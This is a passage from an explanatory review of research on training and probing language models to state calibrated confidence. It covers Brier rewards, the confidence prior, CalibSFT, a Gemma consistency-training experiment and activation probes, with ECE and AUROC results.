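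Results varied widely around the average for the other tests. On TriviaQA, the model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.38 and 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness. On SimpleQA, the Brier-trained model answered only 12% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.34, so it was still very overconfident on obscure facts, although far less than the other model, whose ECE was 0.88. The Brier-trained model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100% on unfamiliar tests, even after training.

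Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. The trained model would have scored 0.23 by always stating its average accuracy, so its confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's activations kept much of their original structure, and the researchers conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

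### When a model almost never writes low numbers

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence levels that a model produces during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open reasoning models on a set of maths problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

They prove that a rarely written number gets only a weak push from training, however good it would be. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing number $i$, $u_i$ is its average reward and $J$ is the average reward over all numbers, the push on that number's logit is

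$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. The push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

This helps explain the training run in which Qwen3-8B's ECE fell without any gain in AUROC. The model moved probability among a few high confidence values until their average roughly matched its accuracy. Its confidence also responded too little to difficulty. On the harder of two maths tests, accuracy was 39.1% lower, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

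Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, which average 0.30 across all the responses. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the training examples cover the whole scale. Wrong responses are used to teach the model to state low confidence, but only right ones are used to teach it reasoning.

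The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over eight maths tests, the kind of question used in training, and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

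Combining supervised training with the reward did best on every measure. On unfamiliar questions, supervised training alone improved calibration but worsened ranking, so its lower ECE there reflects a better overall level of confidence rather than better judgement of individual answers. The reward alone raised the average AUROC in these final tests, even though AUROC had not improved during training. Reinforcement learning can therefore still help when the prior is narrow, although the prior limits what it can achieve.

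### Teaching Gemma to state its own consistency

Supervised training can also fail if the training examples lack low confidence. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence almost every time, to state in one response the confidence that repeated sampling would reveal. Cacioli published the plan, success criteria and stopping conditions before the experiment began.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Because these targets depend on the answer key, they measure how often the model is right, not how consistent its answers are. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. This filter removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the model stated high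 confidence even more often, its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. This result met the published criteria for stopping.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the same answers but randomly reassigned targets, the AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gain.

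The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, which recalibration could largely correct by replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77%. The training targets explain the two extreme values, because the original model had got either none or all of its ten samples right on 85% of the training questions. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the stated confidence.

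Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and says the training recovers about three quarters of that signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct samples, which requires the answer key, so it isn't a realistic upper limit. The positive result also comes from one training run on one model, after the planned version had failed, and needs a new test planned in advance.

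### Probes on a model's activations

Like recalibration, a linear probe needs labelled answers, but it can improve the ranking of answers by confidence because it uses thousands of activations instead of a single score. It also leaves the model's answers unchanged.

Cacioli fitted linear probes to activations from the same 2,000 questions. The main probe, which used last-layer activations at the answer's final token, had an AUROC of 0.805 on new questions, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the entropy of the first token's probabilities. The probe also ranked answers better than the confidence Gemma stated after the rescued training, and it avoided the loss of accuracy that training caused.

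The gap implies that the usual scores leave out information the model has already computed. The entropy of the first token ignores the rest of the answer and reduces a distribution to one number, while Gemma's stated confidence hardly varied. Recalibrating either score with the same labels would not have closed the gap. But part of the probe's advantage may come from the labels, from which it can learn what kinds of question Gemma tends to get wrong.

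*ConfTuner* includes a similar comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. The average AUROC over five tests was 0.592 for the model's original stated confidence, 0.656 for a linear classifier on its last layer's activations, and 0.674 for its stated confidence after training. The classifier thus gave about three quarters of the improvement that training did, without changing the model.

Probes can fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA to train a probe on the last layer of their correctness-trained model. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.10 but its AUROC was only 0.55. On the six other tests, the ECE rose to 0.38 and the AUROC was 0.53. Cacioli tested probes on new questions, but only from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training examples. A probe therefore needs new labelled answers whenever the kind of question changes, and only someone with access to the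 model's activations can use one.
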